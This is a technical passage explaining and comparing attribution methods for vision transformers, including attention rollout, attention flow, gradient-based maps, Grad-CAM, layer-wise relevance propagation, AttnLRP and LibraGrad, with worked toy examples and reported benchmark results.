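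*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention back to the input. Both methods need only the attention weights. They treat the model as a graph in which every token has one node per layer and every attention weight is an edge between two nodes.

### Attention rollout

Rollout begins by averaging the 12 heads of each block $b$ into one matrix $\bar A^b$. This matrix leaves out the residual stream, through which a token also keeps its old vector. Abnar and Zuidema therefore write the update of all token vectors $X$ as

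$$X^{b} = X^{b-1} + \bar A^{b} X^{b-1} = (I + \bar A^{b})\,X^{b-1},$$

where the identity matrix $I$ connects each token to itself. Each row of $I + \bar A^b$ adds up to 2, so they halve it to get shares that add up to 1, and then multiply the matrices of all blocks:

$$\tilde A^{b} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 \bar A^{b}, \qquad R = \tilde A^{12}\,\tilde A^{11}\cdots \tilde A^{1}.$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ has one number for each input token. A patch's number is the sum over all paths from that patch to the final [CLS], where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. ViT-B/16 has about $10^{25}$ such paths per patch, and the matrix product computes the sum without listing them.

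From here the procedure is the same as for a single-layer map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) follows these steps for a ViT with 12 heads. It also runs them during fine-tuning, so that training can make the map more similar to human attention.

Rollout takes little compute. Abnar and Zuidema put its computational complexity at the order of $dn^2$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. For the [CLS] row of ViT-B/16, that is about 466,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to running the model.

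### A two-layer example

Adding a second attention layer to the toy model shows what rollout changes. This version uses attention weights but not value vectors. In layer 1, the sky token takes most of its content from the face, while each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In layer 2, [CLS] attends to the three tokens with the same weights as before.

| Layer and receiving token | To [CLS] | To face | To sky |
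|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, face | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, sky | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Mixing half and half with the identity turns the sky's row in layer 1 into (0, 0.4, 0.6) and the [CLS] row in layer 2 into (0.55, 0.10, 0.35). The face reaches [CLS] directly and through the sky token, while the sky patch has only one route:

$$R_{\text{face}} = 0.10 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.24, \qquad R_{\text{sky}} = 0.35 \times 0.6 = 0.21 .$$

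A map of layer 2 alone would show a bright sky, with 0.70 for the sky and 0.20 for the face. Rollout corrects this by attributing to the face the content that the sky token received from it in layer 1. The matrices must be multiplied with later layers on the left. In the reverse order, the [CLS] row would be (0.55, 0.10, 0.35) regardless of the sky token's attention in layer 1.

The size of the correction depends on the assumed residual share. If $s$ is the share given to attention and $1-s$ the share given to the identity, then

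$$R_{\text{face}} = 0.2s + 0.56s^2, \qquad R_{\text{sky}} = 0.7s - 0.56s^2 .$$

| Method | [CLS] | Face | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 attention alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Rollout without the identity ($s=1$) | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Standard rollout ($s=0.5$) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Rollout with a larger residual share ($s=0.2$) | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The face scores higher only if $s$ is above about 0.45. The standard value of 0.5 is just above this threshold, and it comes from halving the rows so that they add up to 1, not from a measurement of the model.

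### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow between it and the final [CLS]. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must also leave it. The smallest weight on a path therefore limits the flow along it, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights on the path.

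In the two-layer example with half shares, the face can send 0.10 directly and another 0.35 through the sky token. The pipes on that second route have capacities of 0.4 and 0.35, and the smaller one limits the flow. The face's total flow is therefore 0.45, and the sky patch's is 0.35. These values need not add up to 1, because the algorithm computes each one separately and can count the same pipe for several tokens.

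Attention flow is much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give its computational complexity as on the order of $d^2n^4$, which is about 200 billion for ViT-B/16, compared with less than half a million for rollout. Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments for this reason.

Researchers also dispute whether attention flow has a firmer theoretical basis. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that, within a layer, flows are Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a group's total payoff among its members according to what each adds to every possible subgroup. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) shows that the maximum-flow problem can have more than one solution and, because Shapley values are unique, concludes that the claim is false.

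The example has the same ambiguity if one computes a single flow for all inputs together. The total flow is 1, and the 0.35 that passes through the sky token can come entirely from the face or entirely from the sky patch. Both solutions are optimal, but the face gets 0.45 in one and 0.10 in the other. Computing each token's maximum flow separately gives unique values, but here they add up to 1.35, so they are not shares of the total.

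### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on text. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key", not "cabinets". In 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared this ranking with the ranking by attention, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They then repeated the comparison using gradients instead of word replacement.

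A smaller check used 100 sentences and DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained language model fine-tuned to recognise whether a text is positive or negative.

| Method | Word removal, first layer | Word removal, last layer | Gradients, last layer | DistilBERT, gradients, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

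Summaries of this test usually cite the last layer, where rollout raised the result from 0.29 to 0.71. Raw attention from the first layer, where the tokens had not yet mixed, already reached 0.69, so for this small model, choosing a different layer would have done almost as well as rollout. With DistilBERT, none of the methods correlated strongly with the gradients. Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because of the many simplifying assumptions.

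### The assumptions behind rollout

Rollout's derivation treats a head as moving token vectors unchanged, so it ignores $W_V$, $W_O$, the normalisation and the MLPs. A patch can also influence [CLS] by changing the queries and keys of later layers, which changes where [CLS] attends. Rollout takes the resulting weights as given, so it misses this influence. Chefer and colleagues observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens because it assumes that attention combines linearly.

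The fixed residual share is equally doubtful. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens. Adding the residual connection to the attention weights, as rollout does, gave 48–49%. Accounting for the actual vectors and normalisation lowered the average to 16–19%. These are text models, but a share of that size would put the sky ahead of the face in the example above.

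No single split between attention and the residual connection would fit all tokens and layers in a ViT. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares the length of the vector on the residual connection with the length of what each layer adds to it. The [CLS] vector changes little in the first few layers and rapidly in later ones, mostly through the MLPs, which rollout omits. Patch tokens change mostly in the early layers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) concludes that in the larger versions of DINOv2 without registers, the residual connection of [CLS] disconnects the model's global output from the patch tokens. Standard rollout would still give attention half the weight where this happens.

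Averaging the heads in every layer repeats the problem of weighting them equally. Abnar and Zuidema describe a variant that multiplies one chosen head's matrix by the rollout of the layers below, but it still averages the heads in those layers. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) instead weights the heads by gradients of the class score.

Including every layer in the product can also make the heatmap worse. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses heatmaps to decide which patches a device should send to a server for classification. Full rollout accumulated noise from the early layers, and last-layer attention drifted to the background. Multiplying only a selected range of layers worked better than either, but the user has to choose two more settings.

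Because attention weights are never negative, rollout can't represent evidence against a class. The face in the example has a direct path with weight 0.10 and a path through the sky token with weight 0.14. If content from one path raised the cat logit and content from the other lowered it by the same amount, the face would have no net effect, but its rollout score would still be 0.24. Chefer and colleagues make this objection and add that rollout gives the same result for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges the missing class information but uses rollout anyway, because rollout closely follows the routes by which patch information reaches [CLS].

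### How rollout contracts with depth

Each row of the rollout matrix is the map for one token, and multiplying more layers tends to make the rows more alike. A simpler case is to apply one attention matrix repeatedly. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) describes how this eventually yields a stationary vector that does not depend on the starting token.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed the effect for rollout with the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures the difference between the two most dissimilar rows:

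$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}| .$$

It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. If $v$ is the average of all $n$ rows, then every row satisfies

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

When the coefficient is close to zero, the rollout map for [CLS] is almost the same as the map for a patch in the corner of the image. The map may still be uneven, because $v$ can give some input tokens more weight than others, but almost nothing in it is specific to [CLS].

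Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in regression models, not image classifiers. The models predicted a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, each represented by one token, and averaged the tokens at the end instead of reading [CLS]. The coefficient of the rollout averaged over the test data was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the contraction is a poor indicator of how well a model works.

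Much of the decline would occur even if attention were uninformative. If every token attended equally to all tokens, each layer would halve the differences between the rows, and the coefficient after $L$ layers would be exactly $2^{-L}$. For 20 layers that is about 0.000001, close to the measured value. Real attention can shrink the differences more slowly, and Biccari and colleagues stress that their upper bound does not guarantee a decline with depth.

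Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, extended the analysis to ViTs. For rollout averaged over 512 images, the coefficient was 0.093 and 0.075 in two 12-layer DINOv2 models and 0.0022 in the largest DINOv2 model tested, which has 24 layers. Averaging over images cannot raise the coefficient, so the rows for a single image may differ more. Rola does not report the coefficient for the supervised ViT-B/16, but anyone with a rollout matrix can compare its [CLS] row with the rows of a few patches.

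Biccari and colleagues' layer-by-layer bound was five to thirty times too high for these DINOv2 models. Rola proved that the estimate for a single layer is exact only if, in some pair of tokens with the most dissimilar attention rows, each token attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. Among patch tokens, this condition held for nearly every combination of layer and image in DINOv2, but for only 64% of them in ViT-B/16. The excess in DINOv2 therefore comes almost entirely from combining layers and averaging over images, so better single-layer estimates would hardly help.

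The patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model are distinct enough that people use them to outline objects and estimate depth at individual pixels. If attention mixed tokens as rollout describes, these tokens would end up nearly identical. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout omits or simplifies must keep them distinct: the value and output matrices, the MLPs, the normalisation and the actual weight of the residual connection.

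## Gradient maps and relevance propagation

Gradient maps plot the derivative of one class's logit with respect to each pixel, sometimes multiplied by the pixel's value. Unlike rollout, they account for the value matrices, the MLPs and the normalisation, because the chain rule passes through every operation between the pixel and the logit. The map for "cat" can also differ from the map for "dog", because each starts from a different logit. Relevance propagation also works backwards from a logit, but it replaces the chain rule with rules that divide the score among the inputs of each layer.

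### Derivatives with respect to the pixels

The simplest gradient map treats the logit of class $k$ as a function $f_k(x)$ of the pixels $x$ and plots the size of its derivative:

$$M^{\text{grad}} = \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

One backward pass through ViT-B/16 gives all 150,528 derivatives, one for each pixel and colour channel. The map shows which pixels would change the logit most if altered slightly, not how much each pixel contributed to it. In their review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that gradients can vanish, saturate or highlight features that change the score quickly but have little meaning.

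A gradient map looks more detailed than an attention map because it has a value for every pixel. In a ViT, however, the pixels $p_i$ of a patch reach the network only through the product $W_{\text{patch}}\,p_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i} = W_{\text{patch}}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i^0} .$$

The same matrix shapes the gradient in all 196 patches, so some of the fine texture in the map may come from this matrix and not from the photograph.

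Saturation is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose a feature of strength $t$ adds $\min(t, 1)$ to the logit, and $t = 2$ in the photograph. The feature adds 1 to the logit, but the logit's derivative with respect to $t$ is 0, because slightly changing $t$ would not change the logit.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$M^{\text{I}\times\text{G}} = x \odot \nabla f_k(x) .$$

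For a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, these products are exactly the terms of the sum, so the map shows how much each pixel adds to the logit. For a network, they are the terms of a linear approximation at the given photograph. They also have the saturation problem (2 × 0 = 0 in the example), and a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the photograph:

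$$M^{\text{IG}} = (x-x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f_k\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The values add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(x')$, so the map divides the difference between the two logits among the pixels. With a baseline of $t = 0$, the derivative in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the feature scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full effect. The choice of baseline matters because black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, even if they show a black cat.

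Software replaces the integral with a finite sum, which can be inaccurate. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) used 50 steps on 100 ImageNet images. For a large ViT, the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by 8.5 on average. Mehri et al. also prove that a fixed number of steps cannot avoid this instability.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the photograph with random noise $\eta_n$ added. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, write it as

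$$M^{\text{SG}} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f_k(x+\eta_n), \qquad \eta_n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2) .$$

For large $N$, this is the derivative of the average logit over noisy copies. The map shows which pixels matter across a neighbourhood of similar images, and $\sigma$ sets the size of that neighbourhood. Computing the map takes $N$ backward passes instead of one.

All of these maps start from one logit, so in theory they are class-specific, but Chefer and colleagues found that maps of this kind looked similar whichever class they chose. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients solved the problem of noisy maps in large transformers.

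### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM works with a layer inside the network instead of the pixels. Its authors designed it for CNNs, where each channel of a late layer forms a coarse picture called a feature map. In a ViT, one coordinate of the patch tokens, laid out on the 14 by 14 grid, can take the place of a feature map. With $z_{j,m}$ for coordinate $m$ of patch token $j$ at the chosen layer,

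$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{j=1}^{196}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{j,m}}, \qquad M^{\text{CAM}}_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{m=1}^{768}\alpha_m\,z_{j,m}\Big) .$$

The average derivative $\alpha_m$ measures how much coordinate $m$ supports the class. The map is bright where the coordinates that support the class are large, and the maximum removes evidence against the class.

The usual choice in a CNN is the last layer. In a ViT that classifies from [CLS] alone, the gradient is exactly zero for the patch tokens after block 12, the final block, so the map is blank. The same happens between that block's attention layer and its MLP. The last patch vectors with a nonzero gradient are the inputs to the block's attention layer, where they can still affect the keys and values that [CLS] uses. Nishankar and colleagues describe taking the patch tokens "from the final encoder block", which works for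 such a model only if it means these inputs.

In a ViT that averages its patch tokens, the last layer does have a gradient. If the model averages before it normalises, the gradient is the same for every patch, because each patch has equal weight in the mean. Differences in the map then come only from the patch vectors.

Chefer and colleagues pointed out the zero gradients in 2020 and instead applied Grad-CAM to the last layer's [CLS] attention, treating each head's attention map as a feature map. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, which can reverse the result. In the toy model, the cat logit changes by 5 for each unit of attention to the face and by 0.2 for each unit of attention to the sky, an average of 2.6. Multiplying the attention weights by this average gives 0.52 for the face and 1.82 for the sky. With a single head, Grad-CAM on attention weights only multiplies the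 attention map by a constant.

Grad-CAM on the value vectors gives a different result. The derivative of the cat logit with respect to the first coordinate of a patch's value vector is that patch's attention weight, and Grad-CAM averages these weights over the two patches to get (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. The face then scores 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, far above the sky's 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, but the averaging has removed the difference in attention between the two patches. A paper that reports "Grad-CAM" for a ViT therefore needs to specify the layer and the quantity it used.

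### Gradient times attention

Skipping the average avoids both distortions. Gradient times attention multiplies each attention weight by its own derivative. With $f_{\text{cat}}$ for the toy model's cat logit, the results are

$$0.2 \times \frac{\partial f_{\text{cat}}}{\partial A_{\text{face}}} = 0.2\times 5 = 1.0, \qquad 0.7\times\frac{\partial f_{\text{cat}}}{\partial A_{\text{sky}}} = 0.7\times 0.2 = 0.14 .$$

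These are the two patches' direct contributions to the logit, and they add up to 1.14. The match is exact because the calculation treats the attention weights as given numbers and everything after them is linear. For a sum of terms $A_j c_j$, the derivative with respect to $A_j$ is $c_j$, and multiplying it by $A_j$ gives the original term. Starting from the dog logit gives 0.20 and 0.14, so the result is class-specific.

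The score can also be the difference between two logits. Finer-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, explains why one class scores higher than a similar one. For "cat" minus "dog", the face gets 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8 and the sky gets zero, since it adds the same amount to both logits. Differentiating the probability of "cat" is riskier because a very confident prediction would have hardly any gradient. With two classes, it multiplies these values by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a probability of 69% but 0.001 at 99.9%.

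Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves something out, because the softmax makes the patches compete. If $s_j$ is the score of patch $j$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{cat}}}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(c_j - f_{\text{cat}}) ,$$

which is 0.77 for the face and −0.66 for the sky. A slightly higher score for the sky would lower the cat logit, although the sky's direct contribution is positive.

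In a deep network, gradient times attention no longer equals the direct contribution. Even in block 12 of ViT-B/16, the derivative passes through the following MLP and the final normalisation, while a direct contribution by definition excludes the route through the MLP. In earlier blocks, the derivative also passes through the queries, keys and softmax of every later attention layer. The product is then the first term of a linear approximation. It can be far from the effect of removing the patch, and the products for one layer need not add up to the logit. The patch token may also hold content from elsewhere in the image, and no derivative taken in the middle of the network can correct for this.

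### Dividing the logit layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was designed to keep the sum intact. It assigns a total relevance, usually equal to the logit, to the output and divides it among the inputs of one layer after another. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ adds to output $j$ of a linear layer, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_m z_{mj}}\,R_j ,$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. In the toy model, the rule divides the cat logit into 1.0 for the face and 0.14 for the sky if the attention weights stay fixed.

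An activation function such as GELU has one input for each output, so the relevance of each output can be assigned unchanged to its input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule and notes that early versions for transformers left out the MLPs. One of the first applications, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), measured the relevance of individual heads in text models but did not propagate relevance back to the input.

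Relevance is harder to propagate through attention layers and residual connections. An attention layer multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the image, so there is no sum of inputs to divide the relevance among. A residual connection does add its inputs, but the terms can nearly cancel. If a token's old vector adds 1,000 to some output and the layer's update adds −999, the basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into 1,000 and −999, which have the correct total but are useless as individual values.

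### Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method

Chefer and colleagues combined relevance propagation, gradients and rollout in a method that became a standard comparison for later work. It has four steps.

The method first assigns the chosen class a relevance of 1 and propagates it backward. In linear layers, it divides each output's relevance only among the inputs that contributed positively to it. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to an output, they receive 0.6, 0.4 and 0 of its relevance, whereas the basic rule would give them 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25.

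The second step handles additions and matrix products, which combine two sets of activations $u$ and $v$. For a matrix product, the method's general rule assigns the full relevance to each factor and so doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the result. With $S$ for the relevance that arrives and $S_u$ and $S_v$ for the sums that the rule assigns to the two sets,

$$\bar R^u = R^u\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}, \qquad \bar R^v = R^v\cdot\frac{|S_v|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_v} .$$

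After rescaling, the total is $S$ again and neither part exceeds it. For a matrix product, each factor gets half. In the residual example, 1,000 and −999 become 0.5002 and 0.4998. The values no longer explode, but the second has changed sign, so an update that as a whole counted against the output now appears to support it.

In the third step, the method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. The fourth multiplies the blocks together as in rollout. With $R^{b,h}$ for the relevance of the attention weights of head $h$ in block $b$,

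$$\bar A^{b} = I + \frac1{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\big(\nabla A^{b,h}\odot R^{b,h}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{12}\,\bar A^{11}\cdots\bar A^{1} .$$

As in rollout, the [CLS] row of $C$ gives the heatmap.

The first two steps keep the total relevance at 1 in every layer, but the gradients, the removal of negative values and the product over blocks all change that total. The brightness of a patch in the final map therefore does not measure that patch's share of the logit. The map is class-specific because both the relevance and the gradients start from the chosen class.

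In the toy model, the multiplication in the third step widens the gap between the face and the sky. The relevance of 1 at the cat logit divides between them in the ratio 1.0 to 0.14, and half of each share goes to the attention weights, which gives 0.44 for the face and 0.06 for the sky. Multiplying by the gradients of 5 and 0.2 gives 2.19 and 0.012. The face now scores about 180 times as high as the sky, although its direct contribution is only seven times as large. In general, the score here is $A_j c_j^2/(2f)$, so the effect of the value vector counts twice. Achtibat and colleagues criticise the method for approximating an average squared relevance instead of the additive quantity that LRP is meant to measure.

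Squaring can also hide evidence against a class. If the cat coordinate of the sky's value vector were −1, the sky would lower the cat logit by 0.7. Its gradient and relevance would both be negative, so their product would be positive, and the sky would score 1.17 against 8.33 for the face. Removing negative products would not change the sky's score. In a full network, other layers change the relevance before it reaches this point, so the signs may differ, but the rule does not guarantee that opposing evidence disappears.

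Chefer and colleagues tested the method on a ViT-B in 2020. They masked pixels in order of relevance and measured the model's accuracy with 10% to 90% of the image masked. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should preserve it. They also compared the heatmaps with object outlines drawn by people.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
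|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| LRP | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention layer | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The masking tests used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, and the comparison with outlines used 4,276 images. Computing the maps for the true class instead of the predicted one improved the method's score for masking the most relevant pixels from 17.0 to 16.0. LRP's score stayed at 41.9, which suggests that its maps hardly depended on the class.

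The last block alone gave most of the method's advantage. Without the product over blocks, it scored 18.0 and 52.4 in the two masking tests, with an overlap of 59.9. A similar version that used a block near the input did much worse, scoring 27.3 in the test that masks the most relevant pixels. Chefer and colleagues credit most of the gain to combining gradients with relevance.

These were the best results among the methods tested in 2020. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer and co-workers found in 2021 that a simpler rule, which drops the relevance and keeps only the positive part of gradient times attention, was more faithful in layers where one set of tokens attends to another. In the toy model, this rule returns 1.0 and 0.14, and a sky with −1 as its cat coordinate would get zero. The map then leaves out opposing evidence, so a viewer still can't see that it exists.

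### Relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the signs and sends relevance to the attention weights as well as the value vectors. It approximates each operation by a linear function at the current input and divides relevance among the terms. For the product of attention weights and values, $o_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij}v_{jp}$, each factor gets half:

$$R_{A_{ij}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R_{o_{ip}}, \qquad R_{v_{jp}} = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip}}\,R_{o_{ip}} .$$

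The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the scores $s_{ij}$:

$$R_{s_{ij}} = s_{ij}\Big(R_{A_{ij}} - A_{ij}\sum_m R_{A_{im}}\Big) .$$

Each score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance again divides equally between the two. An older variant, conservative propagation (CP-LRP), treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

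The difference matters in the toy model. Of the 1.14 for the cat logit, the values and the attention weights each receive 0.57. The scores before the softmax were 0, 0.69 and 1.95.

| Relevance for "cat" | Face patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, everything through the values | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| AttnLRP, through the values | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| AttnLRP, through the keys | 0.13 | −0.32 |
| AttnLRP, total | 0.63 | −0.25 |

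AttnLRP gives the sky a negative score, and masking the sky does raise the cat logit. CP-LRP cannot represent this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed.

The drawback is that the relevance of the inputs no longer adds up to the logit. The softmax rule takes in a relevance of 0.57 and returns −0.37, and the missing 0.94 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such a term absorbs relevance and technically breaks conservation, unless one counts it as an extra input. The product rule conserves relevance exactly, apart from the small constant that prevents division by zero. In a large ViT, Mehri and colleagues found that the sum of AttnLRP's values differed from the logit by 11.0 on average.

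The equal split between the factors is a convention, and the relevances it produces can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the numbers 2, 3 and 4 relevances of 6, 6 and 12. Multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Either way, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would change the product by 24. The paper confirms the effect in a small network with attention but no softmax, where the multiplications can be done in any order.

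The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 1 to all three scores in the toy model leaves every attention weight unchanged, so the model computes the same answer. But the formula multiplies by the scores themselves, so the totals change from 0.63 and −0.25 to 0.83 and −0.41.

Whether sending relevance through the softmax helps depends on the test. You et al. compared both variants with the effect of deleting single words from the input of BERT, a text model, on two review datasets. CP-LRP matched the effects of these deletions better, although AttnLRP does better in tests that remove or insert many features in succession. CP-LRP's approach of holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. AttnLRP does better on the toy model, but that model has only one layer and a sky patch designed to draw attention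 away from the face. We can't tell from results on text which variant suits a ViT.

AttnLRP is class-specific because it starts from one logit and preserves the sign of the evidence. It needs only one backward pass. It also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network, which a product of attention matrices cannot do.

### Why gradients fail to add up

Instead of new propagation rules, Mehri and colleagues corrected the gradients. They start from the requirement that input times gradient, together with the same product for every bias $b_i$ in the network, should add up to the score:

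$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\cdot x + \sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\cdot b_i .$$

The map that includes the bias terms is called FullGrad. Ordinary CNNs with the usual activation functions meet the requirement because, around almost every input, they compute a linear function plus a constant, but transformers do not meet it.

Multiplying each input by its gradient counts the score twice when the function is a product. For $f = ab$, the derivative with respect to $a$, multiplied by $a$, is $ab$, and the same holds for $b$, so the contributions sum to $2ab$. In a division, the contributions of the numerator and denominator cancel.

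Layer normalisation also makes the sum disappear. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$. The derivative in the direction of the vector itself is therefore zero, and

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{LN}(x)}{\partial x}\,x \approx 0 .$$

Input times gradient, applied to the final [CLS] vector of ViT-B/16, gives 768 attribution scores that add up to about zero, whether the logit is 2 or 20.

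Dividing the toy model's final [CLS] vector (1.14, 0.34) by its length, 1.19, is a simpler form of normalisation that shows the effect on a heatmap. The cat logit becomes 0.96, but gradient times attention gives 0.023 for the face and −0.023 for the sky. These values sum to zero, so they do not divide up the 0.96. The gradient is still correct, because making both contributions larger by the same factor would leave the new logit unchanged. Treating the length as a constant when taking derivatives gives 0.84 for the face and 0.12 for the sky, which add up to the logit again.

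LibraGrad applies this correction to the whole network. It leaves the prediction unchanged and alters only the backward pass:

- In an attention layer, the attention weights are constants, and the gradient passes only through the values.
- In layer normalisation, the standard deviation is a constant.
- In GELU, $t\,\Phi(t)$, the factor $\Phi(t)$ is a constant.
- Where a model multiplies two branches of an MLP, each branch gets half of its usual gradient.

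With these changes, FullGrad's attributions add up exactly to the logit. Mehri and colleagues measured an average error of 0.0 across seven models, compared with 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad. Any gradient method can use the corrected derivatives and stay as class-specific as before. On photographs with two kinds of animal, the corrected maps separated the two classes.

The correction for layer normalisation matters most. In one modified ViT, the complete method scored 71.7 in a test that removes the most important parts of the image first (higher is better). Without the normalisation correction, the score fell to 49.9, close to the 48.0 of uncorrected gradients. Leaving out the attention correction gave 65.2, while leaving out the activation function correction made almost no difference, at 71.6. The corrections also interact, since leaving out both the normalisation and attention corrections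 gave 61.2, better than leaving out the normalisation correction alone.

More than one attribution can add up to the logit, so an exact sum does not make an attribution the only correct one. Mehri and colleagues prove that, for a product of two suitable factors, any weights $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ give the right total. Sending the whole gradient through the values is one such choice. In the toy model, it gives the same attributions as CP-LRP, so the sum is exact but the map does not show the competition for attention.

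FullGrad+, the variant that performed best overall, also produces values that do not sum exactly to the logit. It adds the maps from every layer to the map for the input, so it counts the same logit repeatedly. In a network without biases, the sum would be the logit multiplied by the number of layers. The higher score in the removal test is evidence for FullGrad+, but the proof that corrected FullGrad is complete does not apply to it.

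### Relevance along the residual connection

Rollout gives the residual connection half of the weight in every block. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, propose to estimate its share from gradients. Their method, GradSkip, works only with patch tokens. It starts with a relevance for each patch after the last block $L$,

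$$R_i^L = \frac{\sum_m |\nabla x^L_{i,m}|\,|x^L_{i,m}|}{\sum_j\sum_m |\nabla x^L_{j,m}|\,|x^L_{j,m}|} ,$$

where $\nabla x$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the token's vector. It then sends the relevance back through each block:

$$R^{b-1} = \beta^b\,(\tilde W^b)^{\top}R^b + (1-\beta^b)\,R^b, \qquad \beta^b = \frac{\sum|\nabla x^b\odot x^b|}{\sum|\nabla x^b\odot x^b| + \sum|\nabla x^b\odot x^{b-1}|} .$$

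The first term uses attention to move relevance between patches, and the second keeps it in place. The matrix $\tilde W^b$ combines the heads' attention weights with the lengths of the patch vectors, and each of its rows sums to 1.

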